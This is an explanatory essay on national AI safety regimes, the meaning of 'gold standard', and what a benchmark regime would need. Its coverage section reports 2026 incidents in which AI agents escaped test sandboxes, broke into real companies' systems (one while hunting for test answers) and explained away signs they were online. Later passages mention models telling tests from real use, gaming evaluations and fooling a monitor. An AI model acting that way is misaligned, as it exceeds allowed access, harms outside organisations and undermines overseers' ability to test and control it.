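# National "gold standards" for AI safety regulation, and whether one can be defined

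## What a "gold standard" for AI safety means

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the most capable AI systems, and the rules differ a good deal. The European Union has a broad statute, the AI Act, which came into force in 2024. California enacted a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed that December with its RAISE Act. Britain has no such statute, but a state body, the AI Security Institute, tests new models. A jurisdiction's regime consists of its laws, the official guidance on them, the institutions that apply them, and any voluntary commitments companies have made.

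Politicians, journalists and companies call various regimes the "gold standard", "nation-leading" or a template for everyone else. These claims are hard to check, partly because the people who use these labels mean different things by them.

### Frontier models and the harms in view

The rules discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a holiday, so regulators cannot list its uses in advance as they could for a program that only reads X-rays. Which models count as frontier also changes as newer ones surpass them, so a model that qualified two years ago may be ordinary today.

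Frontier rules aim mostly at rare and very large harms. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026), a guide in Singapore's Straits Times, lists bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, mass disinformation and advanced weaponry. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. That worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when the journalist Paul Sandle reported that some of Anthropic's Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed this days after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had gone rogue.

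A law has to define which models it covers, and a court could not easily apply a phrase like "most capable." Several laws therefore use the amount of arithmetic that went into training a model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers as it processes huge quantities of data, and every adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as large.

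A compute threshold is a legal line based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the AI Act as adopted, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds, about 317 years, to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would reach it in under twelve days, and the Californian threshold in about 116 days.

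A compute threshold is attractive because developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it. But the amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough indicator of how dangerous it is. A developer who finds a more efficient way to train can build a more capable model that stays below the threshold, and a large but less capable model can exceed it.

### Laws, standards, evaluations and pledges

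Suppose the fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A law can require every developer to assess that risk, and a regulator or court can punish a developer who does not. A technical standard specifies which questions to ask the model, how often to ask them, and who grades the answers. An evaluation is the test of a particular model. A pledge is a developer's voluntary promise to do some of this, which the developer can withdraw.

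In practice, voluntary standards and binding laws overlap. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. Companies do not have to follow such standards, but the Commission describes them as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", and it argued for delaying the binding rules because the standards were late. A law on AI safety also does not necessarily require anyone to do anything. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in 2026, sets up independent bodies to assess AI systems, but the scheme is voluntary, according to the California State Senate.

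### Three meanings of the phrase

In medicine, "gold standard" has a fairly exact meaning. It is the test doctors trust most for a given condition, and researchers judge other tests by how often they agree with it. During the covid-19 pandemic, laboratories checked rapid antigen tests against PCR, a slower method that copies and detects the virus's genetic material. If PCR found the virus in 100 people and the rapid test caught 80 of them, the rapid test had a sensitivity of 80%. PCR also made mistakes, but it served as the reference because it was the best method available and because two competent laboratories testing the same sample would usually get the same answer.

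A regime could be a gold standard in this reference sense if people could use it to check other regimes, by putting a model through it and seeing whether another country's procedure reached the same verdict. This requires precision more than strictness. A duty to take "appropriate" measures might be very demanding and still be useless as a reference, because two honest inspectors could interpret it differently.

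People also use the phrase to mean the strictest rule in force. Most journalists probably mean this when they apply it to the AI Act. But strictness depends on how much a law requires, how large the fines are, and whether anyone collects them, and a law can be strict in one of these respects and lax in another.

A "gold standard" can also mean the rule that others copy. The usual example is the "Brussels effect", which *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back* (Foster, 2025) describes as the EU's habit of exporting its rulebook. A rule does not have to be precise or demanding to spread this way.

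California's SB 53 shows how much the meanings of "gold standard" can differ. Other states have clearly followed it. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, credits California with the core disclosure framework, New York with showing that a second state could adopt it, and Illinois with adding independent verification. He argues that states that mirror one another can create "a de facto national standard". Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and his essay also warns the states against "policy creep", so the praise comes from a company that would like states to go little further. There is little doubt, though, that California acted first.

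But SB 53 is not the strictest law. When it passed, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, considered it a step forward but thought its penalties were relatively weak, weaker even than the AI Act's, and wanted stronger minimum thresholds for risk. The law may have spread partly because it required little, but that is a guess. SB 53 also doesn't work well as a reference. It requires developers to publish frameworks for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, but each developer writes its own, so two companies can both comply while holding their models to different levels of safety.

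The AI Act is closer to the opposite case. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called it "by far the world's most comprehensive legal framework on AI" but observed that many countries were moving away from hard regulation. Countries can also arrive at similar rules without copying each other. According to Stan's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued in September 2026 that the United States was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws. If she is right, a resemblance between American and European rules is weak evidence that anyone used the AI Act as a model.

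### Country A and country B

A thought experiment separates the three meanings more clearly than real laws do. Country A has a strict statute that bans releasing any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The fines would ruin most companies, but the country employs no inspectors. Country B has no AI statute, but it has a large and skilled testing institute. Developers give the institute access to their new models before release and usually follow its advice.

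Suppose a developer brings the same new model to A and B. In A, the developer's lawyers write a letter stating that the model complies, and an official files it. In B, the institute's staff test the model for several weeks and find that a patient user can get it to answer requests it initially refused. They recommend a month's delay to fix the problem, and the developer reluctantly agrees.

In the reference sense, the gold standard is the tests that Country B's institute runs. Another country's laboratory could repeat them on the same model and compare results. Country A has no results to compare because it has never reached a verdict on any model under its statute.

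If "gold standard" means the strictest rule in force, A is the gold standard, because B has no rule. B seems stricter in practice, though, since its developer lost a month and A's lost an afternoon. That is a good reason to be wary of using the phrase this way. Calling A the gold standard for its strictness accurately describes the text of its rule, but not how developers behave there.

If a "gold standard" is the rule that others copy, the description of A and B does not show which one qualifies, because that depends on what other countries do. A is more likely to be copied, since a parliament can borrow the wording of a statute in a few weeks, while building an institute like B's would take years of hiring and considerable trust from developers.

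No real country is A or B, but some real cases are similar. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), described a case much like country A's from the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which started with just four inspectors for thousands of mills.

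The EU has a milder form of the same problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. But the EU is still far from country A. According to the Reuters story in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in late August 2026, and these requests could lead to investigations and fines.

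Britain looks much like country B. Its institute has over a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count, and Sandle reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee admires the institute but says bluntly that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the public testers disagree about a model's safety. This makes "usually" a weak assurance, because the cases where a developer ignores advice are unlikely to be a random sample. They will probably cluster where delay would hurt the developer most, for instance when a rival is about to release a stronger model.

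### Who has used the phrase

Clear uses of the phrase "gold standard" by senior officials come from the United States and refer to technology. In his *Remarks* at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance (2025) promised that American AI technology would continue to be "the gold standard, worldwide". VOA, the government's own broadcaster, used the phrase in the headline *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* reports that in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of ensuring that America "sets the technological gold standard worldwide".

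Neither man was praising a safety rule, but Vance described a plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime" and invited other countries to follow that model. So a government can present its light regulation as a reason for others to copy its regime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this federal approach as a sharp departure from the Biden administration's emphasis on governing risk.

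European officials have preferred other terms to "gold standard". Breton (2023), then the commissioner responsible, spoke of Europe's role as "global standard-setter" in *The European AI Act is here!*. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes the law as the "first-ever legal framework on AI" and gives Europe a leading role globally. In an interview on 9 October 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen claimed that Europe was "well equipped" for the safety problems of very capable models.

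*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) uses the term "gold standard" in its account of the interview, but the term is the reporter's, not Virkkunen's. At the corresponding point, the Reuters version carried by Dunya News has "one of the world's strictest frameworks", also the reporter's words. The two articles seem to describe the same conversation, and if so, a writer or editor treated "strictest" and "gold standard" as interchangeable.

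California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has been the most persistent user of near equivalents:

- In September 2025 Newsom called SB 53 "first-in-the-nation" frontier safety legislation, as The Hill reported, and the governor's *SB 53 Signing Message* offered a "blueprint" for AI policy beyond the state's borders.
- On 10 September 2026, on signing two bills about AI auditors, Newsom claimed "nation-leading action", in a statement summarised in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).
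- The same adjective is in the title of a release of 30 September, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).
- It returned on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced recommendations, not yet law, for mandatory standards and a state power to order shutdowns. Newsom told reporters that day that the plan was "a template" for federal rules, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

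Calling a law a "blueprint" or "template" invites others to copy it. "First-in-the-nation" means that a law came before others, which does not by itself make it a gold standard in any of the three senses. "Nation-leading" could mean almost anything, and it is not applied only to California. The trade publication CDO Magazine used it for New York's RAISE Act in *New York Enacts RAISE Act, Setting Nation-Leading Rules for Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The stronger label "blueprint," in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026), came from commentators rather than the state.

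In Singapore, Chee and colleagues call the EU's statute the world's first comprehensive AI law, but they are journalists describing another jurisdiction's rules. They also quote Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, who wants "internationally trusted, independently verifiable safety assurance". This is close to the reference sense of "gold standard", but Zhang was describing a goal and did not claim that any country had reached it.

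British ministers boast about access and expertise, which is consistent with Britain having an institute but no statute on AI. In August 2026 Narayan called Britain's access to models before their release "really, really unique", in an interview quoted in ITPro's *Reports*. The description of Britain as a would-be global leader on AI regulation comes from a journalist, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, which adds that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. In the October speech, Narayan came closer than the other officials here to claiming the medical meaning of "gold standard", saying that the AI Security Institute would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". The institute was due to publish that afternoon an initial view of the areas where it wanted to see progress.

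## What a benchmark regime would need

A benchmark regime is complete and precise enough for people to measure other regimes against it. One way to work out its parts is to imagine removing each one and ask what a developer could then do without breaking any rule. Eight parts seem to matter: coverage, named harms, a required level of safety, evidence, an independent check, a power to stop or delay, incident reporting with penalties, and revision. Someone could reasonably split or merge a few of these, but a regime that lacked any of them would have an obvious gap.

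### Coverage

A strict rule achieves little if it applies to the wrong models. Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which developers and models to cover. California's SB 53 applies once a developer has begun training a model above its threshold, and developers with large revenues have stricter duties, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. Because some dangerous models may fall below such a threshold, Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes a compute band from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ in which a regulator would decide case by case and might consider, for instance, whether a model can plan on its own. This would cover more models, but developers would lose some of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive.

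Deciding when the duties should begin is harder. Rules for products usually start when the product goes on sale, and events in 2026 made that difficult to defend for AI. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

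Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had intruded into three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

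At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to behave as its developers intend. In September, after longer study and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic largely withdrew that view. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly risked harm to finish a task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. But Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release.

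Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm, and promised a report. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted those affected and worked with its testing partner on changes to the procedure.

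The known damage was limited. Developers often switch off a model's ordinary safeguards for tests like these, which is a reason to cover testing rather than exempt it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and may run with fewer restrictions. A precise rule would apply no later than a model's first internal use and would explicitly cover tests.

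Such a rule would also have to cover testers, not only developers. Irregular was the testing partner in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute declared an incident of its own in August, after agents it was testing took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations.

### Named harms and a required level of safety

If a law covers the right models but tells developers only to prevent "serious risks", one developer could guard against biological weapons and ignore cyberattacks, another could do the reverse, and both would comply. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. These categories help organise research, but nobody can test a model for "malfunctions" in general. A precise rule would describe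 the harmful event to be prevented and state how large it must be to count.

Size alone is a poor way to define a harm. One category of reportable incident in the laws of California, New York and Illinois requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known intrusions during tests in 2026 came near either threshold. A definition by type, such as unauthorised entry into an outsider's computers, would have included all of them.

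Choosing which harms to examine is partly a political decision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three policy experts, warns that the public would not trust a body that examined only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

A law that names a harm must also say how unlikely that harm has to be. Otherwise developers will set different levels of acceptable risk, as they can under SB 53. Vague wording adds to the problem. Ayobami cites Meta's safety framework, which distinguished a model that gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe from one that would "uniquely enable" it.

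Ayobami would replace such phrases with a list of tasks for each level of risk. A model that can do any task on a list, or anything equally hard, would fall into that level. One such task is fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This is more concrete, but the job will change as models take over parts of it, which would also change what the threshold means.

Developers who set their own risk limits can also relax them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. A benchmark regime would therefore need limits set outside the company, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm, though nobody yet knows how to choose those figures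 for AI with much confidence.

### Evidence and an independent check

If a developer can choose how to demonstrate safety, it can choose an easy test or publish nothing. Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the document on the model's capabilities and limits that it had committed to publish.

Reliable testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic ran into a related problem when it built a simulated copy of one of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world, and a regulator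 who received only the two percentages could easily misread them.

A precise rule on evidence would specify the version of the model, which safeguards were on, how much time and skill the testers had, and how uncertain the results were. It would also assign the burden of proof, which determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. If the burden had been on developers, they would have had to show that those safeguards were enough before release.

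Someone other than the developer has to examine this evidence. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows that a developer's first account can be wrong even when it is candid. At present, though, outsiders can examine only the evidence that companies choose to share.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the OpenAI breakout. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of events, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

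Anthropic has been more open. Its agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information, and in October the company gave METR's researchers the same level of access to internal systems as its own staff (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). But the initial agreement for the incident investigation ran for eight weeks, and extending it required Anthropic's consent.

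A precise version of this requirement would give the checker a legal right of access, specify what it may publish, and settle who pays. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers who fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Power to stop or delay

An inspector who can only report a serious fault depends on the developer's goodwill to correct it. Ayobami proposes setting the consequences in advance. If a model reached the second-highest risk level and the developer could not reduce the danger enough, the developer could not release it. If a model seemed likely to reach the highest level before the next round of tests and the developer lacked adequate safeguards, development would have to stop.

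The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a gentler version that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. A new American standards body would test models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for sale in the United States. A waiting period gives testers time, but a precise rule would also specify who can extend it, what findings justify an extension, and how the developer can appeal.

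A benchmark regime would also have to specify which activities must stop when problems appear. When Anthropic found signs of trouble on 23 July, it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, but nobody could have ordered it to. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For those models, a power to intervene is much use only before release, because no authority can recall copies people have already downloaded.

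### Incident reporting with penalties

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain why the Hugging Face intrusion arguably fell outside the definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Californian officials reached the same conclusion. One told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

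The paper's main criticism is that the developer doesn't have to report anything until it knows whether a model was deceptive or whether catastrophe has become more likely. Reports are meant to prompt the investigation that might establish those facts.

Voluntary disclosure is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts within weeks of discovering their incidents, while Google confirmed its own only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says that Google kept quiet "for months". That is accurate if counted from the intrusions in May, but Irregular says it notified the affected laboratories in late July, so the silence after that notice lasted about seven weeks. A legal deadline for disclosure would have to specify which event it runs from.

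A precise rule would list events that companies must report even when nobody is hurt, such as a model leaving its test environment or a thief copying its weights. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have powers to investigate, because existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They warn that if a duty to report arises only from a company's own risk assessment, the company has a reason to assess less carefully. Penalties also matter, because a firm that reports honestly attracts scrutiny that a silent rival avoids. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

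### Revision

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a study of what AI could learn from standards in other industries, reports that the US workplace safety agency can take 10 to 12 years to make a new rule. At that pace, an AI rule begun now would be finished between 2036 and 2038.

Rules can become outdated even when everyone follows them. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it do more computation while it answers, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. A precise regime would set a date for reviewing its thresholds, let a regulator amend technical details without a new statute, and specify which changes to a model require new tests.

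### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Older safety regimes already meet most of these requirements, and aviation has the best-known numerical limit. In the United States, a manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that an aircraft's systems are safe before it can sell the design for passenger service. A failure that could destroy the aircraft has to be "extremely improbable". In Europe's matching rules, according to the training company Sassofia (2024), the term means that nobody expects the failure to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of that type.

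The figure attached to this phrase is one in a billion per flight hour, and its derivation is simple. Past accidents suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with failures of the aircraft's systems causing about a tenth of them. That gives one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the next step, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could kill. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives

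10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. The expected number of accidents over that time is at most 0.09 from any one failure condition, but could be as high as nine from all 100 conditions together.

The US Food and Drug Administration also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, mainly through controlled trials on people. But the agency sets no general numerical limit on harm, because it weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. A drug for a deadly cancer can have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

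Trials also miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval and can withdraw a drug.

Nuclear licensing combines a verbal legal test with numerical goals that guide engineers and regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to find "reasonable assurance" that a plant adequately protects public health and safety. The operator has to make the case for its licence, and an NRC document (2000) describes reactor safety as the licensee's responsibility. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, gives the NRC's subsidiary goals. A reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material should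 be ten times rarer. At the limit of the first goal, a country with 100 reactors would expect one damaged core per century.

### What those industries know that AI developers do not

Engineers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of parts rather than proving it by flying. Showing it directly, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or a century of flying by ten thousand aircraft at 3,000 hours each per year.

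If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. If both depend on a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the pair misses the target by a factor of a thousand. The method works because engineers know how the parts fail and can check whether they fail together.

Nobody has a comparable theory for frontier models. Anthropic looked for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. It is also doubtful that safeguards fail independently of the models they monitor. When the company tested a new set of automated monitors on records of its three main incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake, so the model and its safeguard failed for the same reason.

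AI also lacks a useful record of failures. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. These runs came from unusual exercises in which the company had instructed a model to attack something, and the search missed some relevant runs. The rate is therefore almost no help in estimating how often the same model would do harm while managing a company's accounts.

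The design of an AI system also keeps changing. An aircraft manufacturer certifies a fixed design and has to assess later modifications, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days, and the developer's customers can change the model's instructions every hour.

These gaps support the objection that an AI certificate modelled on aviation's could give the public unjustified confidence, because aviation's number rests on decades of accidents and a method of calculation that AI does not have. The Council on Foreign Relations article similarly argues that certification at a single moment fails for systems that change between measurements. It also points out that the American body that oversees stockbrokers, a popular model for an AI regulator, has never had to handle examination results that were national security secrets.

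The usual reply is that AI regulation can borrow the structure of older industries' regimes without their numbers. An AI law could put the burden of proof on the developer, guarantee inspectors access and require reports of near misses without specifying any failure rate. This seems right for most of the eight requirements, but it is weakest for the required level of safety, which has no content until someone sets it.

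Even there, aviation offers a partial answer. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to calculate its probability. The agency instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. For certain brake failures, it limits the consequence, so that a single failure may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance.

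An equivalent for AI might require developers to test hacking ability on machines with no internet connection, however well they expect the model to behave. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. However, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Such a design rule protects against the failures its drafters foresaw, which are probably a smaller share of all possible failures for frontier models than for brakes.

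## Binding duties under a regulator: the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has provisions on most of the eight requirements, and a regulator has been able to enforce those on frontier models since August 2026. The Act is weakest on the required level of safety, because developers largely choose that level themselves.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training material, and give information to businesses that build products on the model. Commission guidelines treat training with more than 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

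Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which means risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, a developer whose model exceeds the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can amend the criteria as technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. This power partly addresses the concern that an efficient developer could build a dangerous model with less compute, but only if the Commission notices the model in time.

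*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the additional duties on a single page. Developers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model from cyberattack. The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how long a test should last.

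### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these rules. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the office could not compel anyone to comply until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as an escalating sequence. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases.

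Under these rules, an AI developer can release a model without a licence or other approval from the AI Office, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for a certificate.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirmed when the powers took effect. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows up to 6%. But the Commission itself fines AI model developers, whereas privacy cases go through national authorities, some of which are short of staff.

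The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and McNeil (2026) counted 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than twice as many technical experts, although it cannot fine anyone. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

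### The Code of Practice, step by step

Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet the Act's duties. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The code's Safety and Security chapter is 40 pages long and applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose a developer has signed the code and is about to release a model that is highly capable in biology.

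The developer first needs a safety framework. It must define levels of capability (which the Code calls tiers), describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next tier. The developer must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release, send the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review it at least once a year.

The next step is to identify the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

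- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The developer also has to look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. For the biology model, one scenario might involve a malicious person with some training but no laboratory experience.

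The developer then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, tracing how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and advised the EU and Britain, said in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that researchers taking this approach start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons and measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

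The Code's rules on testing are fairly detailed. Testers must try to extract dangerous help at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario would, and they must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The resulting risk estimate can be much less precise than the tests, though, because a developer may simply describe a risk as "moderate".

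The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its estimate with the criteria in its framework, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

To reduce the risk, the developer of the biology model might remove some material from the training data, block certain requests or restrict the model to vetted users. It would then repeat the assessment. The Code also requires the developer to protect the model's weights from theft. The attackers it must plan for include a group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

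Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see more than the scores. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

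### Deadlines for incidents

Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

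The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. This avoids much of the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in the American state laws, which let a developer wait until it knows more. An intrusion into another company's systems also qualifies under the list, even if it causes no deaths or billion-dollar losses.

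If the five-day rule covers intrusions during tests, Google's deadline would have passed in early August, soon after Irregular's notice. But reports under the Code go to the AI Office, not the public, so Google's public silence until September does not show that it missed the deadline.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk to each developer, which writes its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office. The criteria have to be measurable in most cases.

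Suppose developer A considers a model unacceptable once it can guide a beginner through 50% of the steps of a known biological attack, while developer B sets its limit at 90%. If a model could guide a beginner through 70% of the steps, A could not release it without better safeguards but B could, and both would have followed the Code's procedure.

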